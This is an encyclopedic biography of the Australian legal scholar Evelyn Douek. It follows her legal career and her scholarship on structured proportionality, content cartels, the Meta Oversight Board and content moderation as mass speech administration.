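# Evelyn Douek: legal career and scholarship on online speech

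## Legal training in Sydney and the Harvard doctorate, 2011 to 2022

Evelyn Douek is an Australian legal scholar who studies how social media companies and governments regulate online speech. She teaches at Stanford Law School in California, where she became an associate professor in 2025. (Her byline often reads "evelyn douek", in lower case.)

Much of her work concerns content moderation, meaning the rules, staff and software a platform uses to decide which users' posts to remove, label, demote or leave up. People usually picture this as a kind of court system, in which a company's policy team writes the rules and a bureaucracy of moderators applies them to one post after another. Douek has called this picture "the rough online analog of offline judicial adjudication of speech rights", a phrase Justin Hendrix quoted to her in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*.

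Courts and platforms work under different law, though. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech but does not bind private companies. A city that fines a resident over a pamphlet has to defend the fine in court. If Facebook deletes the same text, its author has no First Amendment claim against the company. The company may invoke the amendment if a legislature orders it to restore the text. The platform rules that now govern the speech of billions of people therefore developed without constitutional limits, and lawyers have had to ask which principles, if any, should apply instead.

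One candidate is proportionality, which courts in many countries outside the United States use to test limits on rights. Jackson, in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, takes it to mean that governments must justify their intrusions on freedoms and give stronger reasons for greater intrusions. Structured proportionality divides this test into three steps, all of which a law must pass. A judge first checks that the law has a rational connection to its purpose, then looks for an obvious way to achieve the same purpose that restricts the freedom less, and finally weighs the importance of the purpose against the burden on the freedom.

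American judges mostly begin by deciding what category of speech or law is in front of them, and the category largely settles how sceptical they will be. Laws about protest outside abortion clinics show how this differs from the Australian approach. In *Hill v Colorado* (2000), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on approaching people near a clinic, without their consent, to talk to them or hand them leaflets. The majority applied a fairly lenient standard because it classed the ban as a rule about the place and manner of speech rather than its content. Had it classed the ban as a rule about content, the state would have faced "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive. Australia's highest court, the High Court, upheld protest-free zones around clinics in *Clubb v Edwards* (2019). Three of its judges, writing jointly, applied the steps of structured proportionality. Their colleagues reached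 the same result, some of them by other methods, and this disagreement over method became the subject of Douek's first prize-winning article.

### Sydney and the High Court

Douek took a combined degree in commerce and law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, finishing in 2013 with first-class honours. She was executive editor of the *UNSW Law Journal*, a post she describes in her CV as editor-in-chief. According to the journal's *Editorial Board* page, a board of up to 55 law students manages the journal and elects the committee that runs it. Douek also held the undergraduate seat on the university's governing council.

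As a student, Douek interned at Voiceless, an animal rights non-profit, in 2011 and clerked at the commercial firm Herbert Smith Freehills in the summer of 2011–12. She returned to that firm in 2014 as a litigator and banking lawyer, and worked as a litigator at another firm, Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in 2016. *Evelyn Douek*, a biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre she later worked with, describes both jobs as "short stints".

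Between her jobs at the two firms, Douek clerked for Susan Kiefel at the High Court of Australia in 2015–16. Kiefel was then one of the Court's six ordinary Justices, and Douek's CV gives her title correctly. Several biographies of Douek, including the Berkman Klein Center's and the one on her Stanford Law School faculty page, say that she clerked for "Chief Justice" Kiefel. The Court's page *Susan Mary Kiefel AC* dates Kiefel's service as a Justice from 3 September 2007 and her appointment as Chief Justice from 30 January 2017.

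In 2015 Kiefel was one of four judges whose joint judgment in *McCloy v New South Wales* brought structured proportionality into Australian constitutional law. She had been writing about the idea for some years, including in a 2012 article titled "Proportionality: A Rule of Reason". When Douek defended the test in print in 2019, she was defending the method of the judge she had worked for. Readers may want to know about that connection, though it doesn't determine whether her arguments are sound.

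### "All Out of Proportion"

The dispute is hard to understand without knowing that Australia's Constitution has no free speech clause, but that the High Court found an implied freedom of political communication in it in two 1992 cases. In 1997 the judges agreed unanimously on the freedom's source. According to March's *(Don't) Read Between the Lines*, they reasoned from the words requiring that the people directly choose their members of parliament, because electors cannot make that choice unless they can communicate about government and politics. The freedom therefore limits what legislatures may do but does not give each citizen a personal right to speak.

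To decide whether a law infringes it, the Court asks whether the law burdens political communication, whether its purpose is compatible with representative government, and whether it is "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to that purpose. The main difficulty is the last phrase, which states a conclusion but gives judges no method for reaching it. In *McCloy*, a challenge to New South Wales limits on political donations, the four judges supplied a method by adding the steps of structured proportionality to that final question. Justices Stephen Gageler and Michelle Gordon also voted to uphold the donation limits but objected strongly to the new method.

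Some judges still objected to structured proportionality. In a 2016 voting case, Gageler warned against letting an "ill-fitted analytical tool" become "the master". A year later the Court heard *Brown v Tasmania*, a challenge to a law against workplace protests. Bob Brown, a former leader of the Australian Greens, and Jessica Hoyt brought the case after police charged them over a protest in the Lapoinya Forest. AUSPUBLAW's *The trajectory of structured proportionality in implied freedom of political communication cases* (2017) records that they won by five votes to two, but the majority did not agree on the method. Stone's *Proportionality and Its Alternatives* (2020) counts five of the seven judges as accepting the test after *Clubb*, with Gageler and Gordon still opposed.

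Douek (2019) sided with the majority in *All Out of Proportion*, an article she wrote as a doctoral candidate at Harvard and published in the *Federal Law Review* in December 2019. She groups the critics' objections into three and concedes that each has particular force in Australia, where lawyers expect judges to stick closely to legal texts and defer to parliament.

The first complaint is that the test is indeterminate. In its last step a judge has to compare, for example, the value of cleaner elections with a loss of political debate, and the two have no common unit. Justice Geoffrey Nettle, who used the test, admitted this but replied that the law weighs incommensurable things all the time. Douek replies by asking, "compared to what?" Judges who ask only whether a law is "appropriate and adapted" have to make the same comparison, with less guidance and less obligation to show how they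 made it. Her reply seems right, but it shows only that the test is no worse than the formula it replaced. Some other method might still be better than both.

Critics also say that judges who weigh a law's benefits against its burdens are doing parliament's job. Douek responds by pointing to changes that the Court had made to the imported test. For example, a less restrictive alternative counts against a law only if it is "obvious and compelling". An earlier Chief Justice, Robert French, had explained that this qualification guards against courts substituting their own legislative judgments for those of parliaments. The remaining complaint is that the test does not suit a freedom that exists only to protect a system of government. Douek gives much the same answer, that the test's supporters on the Court were already tailoring it to that setting. Stone defended the test on similar grounds.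 She conceded that a strong commitment to fundamental rights is foreign to the Australian Constitution, but argued that a court can use structured proportionality as a method of analysis without taking on that commitment.

Gageler and a former Chief Justice, Sir Anthony Mason, preferred something closer to the American practice of sorting laws into categories, and Douek argues against this at the end of the article. She finds nothing promising in the American case law, including *Hill v Colorado*, or in the first Australian experiments. She quotes the American scholar Kathleen Sullivan, who pointed out that a supposedly neutral rule requiring listeners to consent will favour popular messages, because people agree to hear those. She also cites a 1996 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor, which presents much of First Amendment doctrine as an indirect search for improper government motives.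 If that is correct, judges use the categories in place of openly examining the government's motives.

Douek considers the objection that there is little reason to fight over method when the judges nearly always agreed on who should win. She answers that the Court was already vulnerable, because it had discovered the freedom after ninety years in which no judge had mentioned it, and that quarrelling in public about how to apply it damaged the Court's legitimacy. At some point, she writes, the damage from "warring judgments over method" may exceed the damage from choosing even the worst option available, and structured proportionality is not the worst. This is a persuasive argument for settling on a method but a weaker one for choosing proportionality, because it would support any test the judges could agree on.

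The article won the Australian Association of Constitutional Law's Saunders Prize, for writing on constitutional law in Australian journals, in 2020 and received an honourable mention for the Zines Prize. The High Court has since moved away from the article's position. Gageler became Chief Justice on 6 November 2023, and AUSPUBLAW's *A Chance to Close the Proportionality Chapter in Australian Constitutional Law* (2023) called his appointment a chance to abandon the proportionality test. Kirk (2024), a New South Wales appeal judge who had written on proportionality since the 1990s, saw some merit in the criticisms of how Australian courts had applied the test. In *Babet v Commonwealth*, a 2025 case about the registration of political parties, a majority of the High Court held that judges need not use it in every case. Justice Jacqueline Gleeson added that the outcome of a case had never depended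 on the test, which supports Douek's observation about outcomes but not her conclusion.

In April 2026 all seven judges struck down Victoria's rules on political donations in *Hopper v Victoria* (2026). McNamara (2026), in *Money, It's a Hit*, describes how four of them, including Gageler and Gordon, wrote jointly and relied on the older three questions. Justice James Edelman wrote separately that a test based on structured proportionality "should now be treated as dead", though he wanted to keep the search for less restrictive alternatives. The test still has defenders, including March, who argues, much as Douek did, that it makes judges expose their reasoning. Douek's 2019 position has lost for now, but the problem she complained of remains. The judges in *Hopper* gave four sets of reasons, and LSJ's *Recapping 2025*, a review for practising lawyers, left open whether a rival approach called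 "calibrated scrutiny" would replace the test.

Proportionality stayed with her in a different setting, since in 2021 she would apply it to the rules of social media platforms.

### Harvard

Douek had moved to the United States in 2016 for a master's year at Harvard Law School. A couple of weeks after she arrived, according to Stanford Law School's magazine profile *Evelyn Douek*, she was in a course with Kagan, by then a Justice of the US Supreme Court. She found it "totally mystifying" that her classmates seemed afraid of saying anything politically incorrect. When Kagan asked for views on one of the Court's opinions, Douek attacked its "emotive reasoning", although she agreed with the result. She remembers "a bit of silence" afterwards. Martha Minow, then the school's dean, was sitting in on the class and recalled a student willing "to take on even controversial subjects fearlessly". Minow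 later became her principal doctoral supervisor.

Douek completed the requirements for a Master of Laws (LLM) at Harvard, but the records differ on whether she took the degree. Her CV and Stanford faculty page both list an LLM from Harvard in 2017, while the entry on her Harvard Law School page reads "requirements fulfilled, degree waived".

When the year ended, Douek had no plan to study online speech, but she knew she wanted to teach. A friend suggested a doctorate as a way to "think about things". Douek told the profile's writer that she was putting off a decision about her life, which she called "the worst possible reason to do a doctorate". In 2017 she enrolled in the SJD (Doctor of Juridical Science), Harvard's research doctorate in law. For the first two years she also advised LLM students and worked as a teaching assistant in legal research and writing.

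Douek found her subject at a conference on fake news at Harvard in 2017. The 2016 presidential election had made false stories on social media a national worry, and she began reading everything she could find about how platforms decide what stays up. She also began writing about the topic, including Facebook's decision to create an outside board to review its content decisions. "Not a lot of people were writing about that," she said later. Her training happened to suit the topic well. The dispute over *McCloy* was about how a decision-maker should justify limits on speech, and the platforms were limiting speech on a vast scale with much less practice at justifying it.

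Her dissertation is titled "Digital Constitutionalism and Techlash". Scholars use "digital constitutionalism" for attempts to hold power over the internet to constitutional standards, such as respect for rights and fair procedure. "Techlash" is the journalists' word for the public turn against large technology companies in the late 2010s. Harvard lists a field of research under each supervisor. She studied comparative free speech with Minow, and psychology and speech regulation with Cass Sunstein, who is known for applying behavioural research to law. Her field with Jack Goldsmith, a scholar of international law and the internet, was "cyber-jurisdiction", the question of which country's law governs what happens online. She was a lecturer at the law school in 2020–21 and completed the doctorate in May 2022.

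## Lawfare, the Berkman Klein Center and the Facebook Oversight Board, from 2017

Douek began writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, in December 2017, a few months into her doctorate. The CV on Stanford Law School's website lists 21 of her posts there up to June 2021. About half concern the Oversight Board, the body Facebook created to review some of its content decisions and advise on its rules. She was a contributor and podcast co-host at Lawfare. Neither her CV nor her Lawfare author note mentions an editorial position.

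Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, raised the idea of a "Supreme Court" for his company in an interview that Vox published on 2 April 2018, and Douek published an analysis of it on 5 April. She also followed Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar, and wrote for general readers in *The Atlantic*, *Slate* and *Wired*. By January 2021, when major platforms suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, reporters were turning to her regularly. The Berkman Klein Center's list of her press appearances has three *New York Times* articles from that month, alongside her own pieces in *The Atlantic* and Lawfare.

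From 2019 to 2022 she hosted the podcast *Arbiters of Truth* with Quinta Jurecic, another Lawfare writer. The title echoes platform executives' frequent statement that they did not want to be "arbiters of truth". The 9pm Edict (2022), an Australian podcast that had Douek on as a guest, describes it as a weekly show about disinformation. The hosts interviewed experts on the law and policy behind current arguments over online speech. Episodes went out on Thursdays in Lawfare's main podcast feed, and in 2022 Lawfare gave the series its own feed.

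Some guests questioned the alarm over disinformation. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told the hosts that false stories might matter less to political discourse than people assumed. The Lawfare Podcast billed part of the conversation as "the fake news about fake news". After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat explained how researchers piece together evidence from material that anyone can find online. In another episode that year, "When Doctors Spread Disinformation", two emergency physicians discussed state medical boards, which license American doctors, as a possible remedy outside the platforms.

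Douek was an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center from 2019 to 2022 and has been a faculty associate since. In autumn 2020, during her year as a Harvard lecturer, she and her supervisor, Martha Minow, taught a course called "Freedom of Speech Frontiers: Comparative and Global Perspectives". That October, she and Julie Owono spoke at a Center event on how platforms were preparing for disinformation around the US election.

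### Content cartels

In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) warned that platforms were agreeing among themselves on what to remove, and that no outsider could check the results. She called such an arrangement a content cartel. The term is a little loose, as she partly admits, since ordinary cartels are secret and these companies advertised their cooperation. Most critics of Facebook in these years worried that one company had too much control over what people could say, but the danger Douek described would remain even if regulators broke the company up.

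The model came from efforts to stop the spread of images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 the researcher Hany Farid and Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, software that turns an image into a digital fingerprint, or "hash". Non-profit organisations keep databases of these hashes. A platform compares each new upload with the database and blocks any match before it appears. Facebook adopted the software in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016.

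Few people object to this use, because the harm is severe and almost everyone agrees on what material qualifies. Terrorist material is harder to define. In 2016 technology executives resisted a similar database for it, and one predicted that governments "would all come knocking". In response to attacks in Paris and Brussels, European Union legislators threatened to legislate if the companies did not act voluntarily. By the end of the year the companies had announced the database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs it.

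The response to the October 2019 shooting in Halle, Germany, shows joint removal at its best. The gunman streamed his attack live, imitating the man who had murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, that March. After the Christchurch video spread widely, governments pressed the companies to put more resources into the forum. When a company finds a copy of a video, it can add the video's fingerprint to a shared database, which other members can use to block copies on their own services. Douek reports that the forum's greater capacity was credited with keeping the Halle video from going viral.

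But mistakes in a shared list also spread to the services that use it. In 2008 a British non-profit, the Internet Watch Foundation, wrongly added the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions, to its list of child abuse images. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most web users in the UK could not edit any page on the site. People noticed the error because Wikipedia is prominent. A government that calls its opponents terrorists might get a protest video onto a shared list while attracting much less attention, and the video could disappear from many services at once.

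The legal scholar Danielle Citron had already described "censorship creep", in which a tool built to suppress one kind of speech comes to suppress others. Douek argued that cooperation between platforms spreads in the same way. By 2020 politicians and researchers were citing the earlier databases as models for joint action against foreign influence campaigns, faked videos and hate speech. She wanted some cooperation to continue, since investigators had traced one suspected Russian operation across more than thirty platforms and no company could deal with that alone. But she asked for independent oversight, which supporters of these schemes tended to promise at the start and then leave out. Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend each other's work, praised the paper as a "careful and thoughtful exploration" of the choice between centralised and distributed moderation.

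### Australia's law and the Senate committee

Australia, Douek's own country, also responded to the Christchurch killings by making it a crime, in April 2019, for online services to fail to remove "abhorrent violent material" quickly. The term covers recordings that perpetrators or their accomplices make of acts such as murder, torture and terrorism. Individuals risk prison, and companies risk fines of up to a tenth of their annual turnover.

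Douek criticised the law in the *Australian Law Journal* in 2020, in an article subtitled "Shouting 'Nerd Harder' and Drowning Out Speech". "Nerd harder" is a technologists' joke about politicians who assume that engineers could solve any problem if they tried. In her April 2018 Lawfare post, *The Supreme Court of Facebook*, she had given an example of the technical difficulty, YouTube's inability to tell terrorist content from evidence of war crimes. A company that can't tell them apart and faces criminal penalties has a strong incentive to delete both.

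In June 2020 she gave evidence on misinformation to the Australian Senate's Select Committee on Foreign Interference through Social Media. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the technology site ZDNet headlined its report "Australia warned to not ignore domestic misinformation in social media crackdown".

### What Douek hoped for from the Oversight Board

Douek's first response to Zuckerberg's "Supreme Court" consisted mostly of questions, and she used Myanmar to test the idea. United Nations investigators had said that hate speech on Facebook helped to drive violence there against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook struggled in Myanmar because it lacked independent people with local knowledge. Douek asked how "a new tribunal sitting in Menlo Park", the California city where Facebook was based, would supply them. She also doubted that moderators would have the time or training to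 apply the tribunal's rulings thousands of times a day.

Douek also had a theory about Facebook's motives, which she borrowed from Cass Sunstein, another of her supervisors. Some owners of segregated hotels and restaurants had supported American civil rights laws because they wanted Black customers' money but feared what their white neighbours would say if they desegregated by choice. The laws let them desegregate without taking the blame. Douek suggested that Facebook might likewise want someone else to make decisions that were bound to anger part of its public.

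Zuckerberg announced a firm plan that November. Douek responded within days in *Facebook's New 'Supreme Court' Could Revolutionize Online Speech* (2018), and she was more hopeful than before. She still thought he had set the new body "an impossible goal" by asking it to reflect the values of people around the world. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but protected by American law, and no ruling could satisfy both. She warned that the body would be weak if it could review deletions but not decisions to demote a post so that few people see it. Even so, she thought it could give users somewhere to appeal and give free speech online a meaning beyond "whatever the platform says it is".

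*Facebook's "Oversight Board"* (2019), published in the *North Carolina Journal of Law & Technology*, developed these reactions into a theory. Douek argued that the Board could play two modest roles. It could expose blind spots and inertia in Facebook's rule-making, and it could give public reasons for disputed decisions, so that people who disliked a rule might still come to accept it. In her view, the Board could never correct more than a tiny fraction of Facebook's mistakes, and it lacked the authority to settle speech rules for the world.

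She drew on research about courts in authoritarian states to explain why Zuckerberg, who controlled the company almost completely, would accept any check on his power. Rulers tolerate some judicial independence because courts make a regime look more legitimate and draw controversy away from it. She suggested that the Board use "weak-form" review, in which a court gives its view of a rule but does not always have the last word. She thought this might suit online speech because conditions there change quickly.

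The Board Facebook built fitted this modest picture fairly well. Its decision on a post binds the company, at least on paper, but Facebook only has to reply publicly to its policy recommendations. At first, users could appeal only when Facebook had removed something. The Board had no power over advertising or the ranking of posts, a limitation Douek later joked she had written about "far too often". When Facebook named the first members in May 2020, she called the Board an experiment that was neither a complete fix nor a façade. In the essay, which the Berkman Klein Center (2020) excerpted, she wrote that it might yet become a Supreme Court, or a "Potemkin court". Israel's Supreme Court cited the essay the following year.

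### The Trump ruling

In January 2021 Douek argued in Lawfare that the Board should review Trump's suspension, and Facebook referred the case ten days later. On 5 May the Board upheld the original restriction on Trump's accounts but criticised how Facebook had imposed it. It left Facebook six months to decide what to do next, including whether to restore the accounts.

In Lawfare that day, Douek offered a "realist take" that the members had avoided controversy to protect the Board's legitimacy. She developed the complaint in *The Atlantic*, writing that the Board had "passed up an opportunity to lay out specific principles" for decisions that nothing else constrained (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2021). She still thought the Board was filling a real gap in the law, which made its silence more frustrating.

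Facebook replied in June by setting the suspension at two years. Douek rated the company's answer "Better Than a Kick in the Teeth, but Not Much" in the headline of her Lawfare analysis.

### "The Empty Promise of Legitimacy"

Three years later she reviewed the Board's record up to mid-2023 in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024). (Facebook had renamed itself Meta in 2021.) She starts with the Board's successes, which she doesn't consider trivial. The company had not captured the Board. Its members had pushed at the limits of their powers, extracted information that Meta had never published, and won reforms that campaigners had sought for years. One of her two hopes from 2019, that the Board would unblock Facebook's rule-making, had partly come true.

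Douek's best evidence that the Board had not fulfilled the hope for public reasoning is a set of three cases about warning screens, which cover an image until the user clicks through. In June 2022 the Board approved a screen for a video of a wounded person in Sudan, finding that it placed no "undue burden" on viewers. Five months later it rejected one for a photograph of what looked like a dead body in a Ukrainian street, saying that the screen inhibited free expression. It listed the Sudan decision among its sources but did not discuss it. In June 2023 it approved a screen for a video of Armenian prisoners of war and acknowledged the conflict with the Ukrainian case, but did not explain it in detail. Douek accepts that the cases might be reconcilable, perhaps by how gory each image was. She objects that the Board did not reconcile them, which leaves moderators no better informed about how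 to treat the next such image.

The Board explained little in case after case, even though it used a structured test that should have helped it explain its decisions. It assessed Meta's rules under international human rights law by asking whether a restriction was clear, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary and proportionate. Douek had defended a closely related proportionality test in Australia, partly because it obliges judges to show their reasoning. Human rights law developed to restrain states, so the Board's members needed to say how it applies to a company, and mostly they did not. Their record is evidence against any strong claim that a structured test makes decision-makers candid.

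They also produced little. The Board had more than twenty members for much of this time and issued 45 decisions in its first three years, while the nine judges of the US Supreme Court gave full opinions in sixty cases in one term. The Board liked to cite its huge number of appeals as proof of demand. Douek sets the roughly 3,500 appeals a day in 2022 against the 35.6 million pieces of content on which Meta was taking action daily by the end of that year, or about one appeal for every 10,000 actions. (Her article puts the share far below this, at under 0.0001 per cent, apparently because of a slip with the decimal point.)

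It was also impossible to tell what good the decisions did. The Board counted how many of its recommendations Meta carried out, but rarely asked what happened to users afterwards. In early 2023 it reported that Meta was sending more posts to human reviewers because of its advice. Douek argues that this is an improvement only if more human review leads to better outcomes, which no one had shown.

The Trump ruling was the first of several in which the Board handed a question back to Meta. In July 2022 Meta asked the Board whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19. In April 2023 the Board told it to keep the policy for now and start a process to reassess each of the 80 banned claims. "[W]asn't that exactly what Meta was asking the Board to do?" Douek writes. In a case about Meta's long-disputed ban on female nipples, the Board told the company to study the human rights effects and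 define its own criteria. Douek's 2019 preference for weak-form review does not excuse these rulings, because a court whose decisions can be overridden still has to make an argument.

Douek explains the pattern by the Board's incentives. The Board depends on Meta, which can ignore it at any time, and on the public, whose approval gives Meta a reason not to. Meta may walk away if members are too harsh, but the Board looks like a sham if they are too gentle. One member said openly that "we can't be too tough, lest this experiment kind of fail on inception". The safest course is to criticize Meta's procedures and leave the hard question open. Academics and journalists still came to respect the Board more. Douek concludes that legitimacy, in the sense of people accepting an institution, is a poor measure of whether it does its job. Her explanation fits the cases well, though she concedes that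 nobody can know whether a bolder Board would have gained as much influence.

The Board has serious defenders. In *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, published a year before Douek's article, Helfer and Land (2023) argue that it could become a meaningful check on Meta. They grant that it decides few cases, has narrow powers and relies on Meta's money, limits they call "daunting", but point out that international human rights courts also face too many complaints and depend on the continued support of the states that created them. Martha Minow, Douek's former supervisor, and Newton Minow have presented the Board as an example for the rest of the industry. Six of the Meta employees who carry out the Board's rulings told a Lawfare writer about hard-won reforms, some made despite resistance from colleagues, and singled out changes to "cross-check", a programme that had given prominent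 users special treatment.

These are good answers to critics who call the Board a sham, but Douek is not one of them. She takes its narrow powers as given and asks what the members did with them. The comparison with human rights courts does not explain why they did not reconcile the warning-screen cases. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what standard to judge the Board by. Douek herself says it is an improvement on Zuckerberg deciding alone and in private, but she considers that "a low bar".

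## The two theories of content moderation and the move to Stanford, 2021 to 2022

In April 2021 the Oversight Board was still working through its early cases, and it would only ever see a small fraction of what Facebook removed. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), published in the *Columbia Law Review* while Douek was a lecturer at Harvard, set out a theory of all the other decisions. The article begins by discussing face masks.

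On 6 March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks, to stop people from exploiting the pandemic for profit. A month later Facebook's software was applying the ban too widely, which hindered volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff. It also missed some of the profiteers, whose advertisements kept running and earning Facebook money. In June, shortly after the World Health Organization changed its advice on masks, Facebook relaxed the ban to allow advertisements for non-medical masks.

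Douek doesn't deny that these were mistakes. But any rule that software applies to millions of advertisements will block some innocent ones and miss some guilty ones, so we learn little from examples of either. She would rather ask whether the ban did enough good to justify the speech lost, and whether Facebook should have accepted blocking some volunteers to catch more profiteers, or the reverse. She uses "proportionality" to mean weighing a rule's harms against its benefits, and "probability" to mean choosing between the two kinds of mistake.

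### The end of posts-as-trumps

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, arguing that a right means little if a government can override it whenever the collective benefit looks larger. Douek adapted the phrase, calling the big platforms' early approach "posts-as-trumps." A post stayed up unless it fell into one of a few forbidden categories. Twitter's first rules were 568 words long, and YouTube's first moderators worked from a single page.

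American law made this easy, since it shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The platforms' lawyers had also trained in the First Amendment tradition, which sorts speech into categories. That approach suited them because they could say they were only classifying posts, not judging their worth.

Sorting by category doesn't always favour speech. Facebook generally removed images that its moderators classed as nudity, including paintings, pictures of breastfeeding mothers and a Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph from the Vietnam War. On political advertising, Facebook exempted politicians from fact-checking, while Twitter refused political advertisements altogether. The outcomes were opposite, but both companies chose a blanket rule that spared them from judging individual advertisements.

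Douek thinks this approach broke down in the second half of the 2010s. Platforms could hardly claim to be neutral when their own software decided which posts to amplify. Harassment, election interference and the violence in Myanmar had turned much of the public against them, and the platforms kept adding inconsistent exceptions. They also had users around the world, including in countries where courts openly weigh speech against other interests. In 2018 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, admitted that the company's first rules "likely over-rotated on one value". By 2019 Facebook was listing authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity as reasons to limit expression.

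Proportionality, the method Douek had defended for Australian courts, has a practical advantage online because a platform usually has more options than a court. It can label a post, put a warning screen over it, restrict sharing or show it to fewer people. Under a proportionality test, a label may be the right response to a harmful post because it is the least restrictive measure that works, whereas treating posts as trumps makes the label look timid, since a post either breaks the rules or doesn't.

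Much of Douek's evidence that platforms had adopted proportionality consists of statements by executives, and she concedes that companies had so far applied the test "very badly indeed". She also says that a platform cannot be applying it correctly without giving reasons in a structured way, and that no platform did this. She documents companies weighing speech against other interests, mostly in private and case by case. That is a real change from the early years, but it falls some way short of the test she had in mind.

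A familiar complaint about balancing interests is that judges cannot compare unlike things, and the problem is worse for companies. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court once likened such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek adds that platforms must do it "using only a hammer while wearing a blindfold". Platforms have no public mandate, they profit from the outcome, and no body of law sets how much weight their own commercial interests should have.

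Douek nonetheless leaves the task with the companies, because she sees nobody else who could do it. American lawmakers could not ban the video of the Christchurch massacre under the First Amendment, for example, though few people want platforms to host it. Governments also lack the staff and technology to moderate at the scale of the platforms. So she demands that companies work through the steps of the proportionality test in public when they write a rule, and name the interests they weighed.

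### Choosing which mistakes to make

The case for probability starts with the number of decisions involved. Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day. If, for illustration, 99 per cent of those decisions were correct, Facebook would have made about 1.05 million mistakes in three months, or roughly 11,400 a day. At 99.9 per cent, there would still be more than 1,100 a day. These figures exclude harmful posts that Facebook failed to act on. They also exclude spam and fake accounts, which would raise the number of actions to over 2.4 billion.

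A company can reduce mistakes by improving its software, but at any given level of quality, it can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. For example, a program might score each advertisement for how likely it is to break the mask ban and block everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more profiteers but also more volunteers. Whoever sets it decides thousands of cases before anyone posts an advertisement.

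Even for images of child sexual abuse, the most aggressive detection setting isn't obviously best. Douek's example is Cloudflare, an internet services company that in 2019 gave its customers a tool for detecting such images. Cloudflare explained publicly that a loose matching standard could produce enough false reports to overwhelm the people who deal with real ones. It let each site choose its own threshold.

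Platforms rarely talk like this, but they came close in March 2020, when they sent their moderators home, relied more on software and warned users to expect mistakes. They could have removed less content instead, but chose not to because of the danger from false medical claims and spam. Douek regards moderation during the pandemic as an exaggerated version of normal practice. Facebook, for example, had earlier taken nearly a year to write its ban on white nationalism, largely because it was working out what innocent speech each possible wording would also prohibit.

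Telling companies that error is inevitable risks giving them an excuse for their failures, and Douek gives a good example. In August 2020 Facebook failed to remove a militia's page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake", but it later emerged that users had reported the militia's event 455 times, accounting for 66 per cent of all event reports that day. Although one missed page among millions might be bad luck, a company that overlooks two-thirds of a day's event reports has a defective system. Outsiders could tell the difference only because a journalist obtained the figures. Douek therefore wants platforms to disclose and defend their error rates. She concedes that without verified figures nobody outside the companies can say whether a particular rate is acceptable.

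Some critics would prefer smaller platforms. Douek answers that the volume of speech would stay the same however many companies shared it. Her answer addresses the total number of decisions but not the error rate, which might fall if moderators knew their communities better. She concedes that structural reform is probably part of the solution.

She advises lawmakers to stop punishing platforms for single mistakes. The threat of a penalty, as in Australia's law on violent material, encourages platforms to delete anything doubtful, because they gain almost nothing from keeping one more post online. Short removal deadlines have a similar effect, because only software can meet them. She prefers the approach of bank regulators, who check that a bank has proper controls rather than penalising each unlawful transaction. Independent auditors would similarly check platforms' figures.

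People have already accepted a similar trade-off with spam filters, which work on probabilities and sometimes block legitimate messages. Civil liberties groups objected early on, but hardly anyone now objects that the filters restrict spammers' speech. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the trade-off look less contentious than it is for hate speech, because users broadly agree about what spam is and don't agree about what hate speech is.

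### Moderation as administration

Douek spent 2021–22 at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a free speech organisation that had published her essay on content cartels. The institute announced her as an associate research scholar and later listed her as a senior research fellow, the title Tech Policy Press used when it interviewed her in March 2022. By then she was circulating a draft of her next major article, titled "Content Moderation as Administration", which the *Harvard Law Review* published that December under a new title.

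In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) turns from how platforms should weigh speech to how anyone could hold them to account. She criticizes the idea of moderation as a kind of court system, which she calls the standard picture. This view leads people to ask for what courts provide, such as notice, reasons and a right of appeal. She calls the result "accountability theater", because users get more procedure but the system that produced the mistakes does not change.

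Takedowns of Syrian users' evidence of war crimes illustrate the problem. A company has set its software to remove violent footage quickly, accepting that it will also remove some footage it should keep. An appeal may restore one video, but the setting doesn't change, so the software removes the next one. Reviewers who consider appeals one at a time may never discover that the removals have a common cause, and publishing the reasons for each ruling would not reveal how the company chose the setting. Douek adds that correcting errors for individuals can make things worse for users as a group.

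Much of what platforms do also never goes through anything like a court process. *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), Cory Doctorow's detailed summary of the draft on Pluralistic, gives examples. Security teams remove networks of accounts for coordinated behaviour, whatever the posts say, and keep their methods secret so that attackers can't adapt. Spam filters delete vast amounts of material with almost no public debate. Platforms act jointly with each other and with governments, and they hire outside fact-checkers. They also demote posts, and a user may not know that there is anything to appeal.

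Douek instead sees content moderation as "mass speech administration". A rough comparison is a benefits office that handles a million claims a year. To judge it, an inspector would want to know how the office trains its staff, which groups' claims it most often gets wrong and whether managers have an interest in refusing people, because rereading a few disputed letters would not be enough. Administrative law, which governs public agencies, has long dealt with such questions. In an admiring review in Jotwell, the legal scholar Ari Waldman linked her approach to "collaborative governance", in which public regulators supervise a company's internal processes and draw on its expertise.

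Douek's reforms, as Pluralistic describes them, begin inside the companies. She wants platforms to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those whose success depends on growth, advertising revenue or political lobbying, much as agencies often separate the people who write rules from those who enforce them. The two groups would report to different managers. A lobbyist worried about offending a senator would then have less power over what happens to the senator's posts.

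She would also have platforms disclose their contacts with third parties who help decide what stays up. If government officials had special channels for flagging posts, the companies' transparency reports would have to show how often officials used them and on what grounds.

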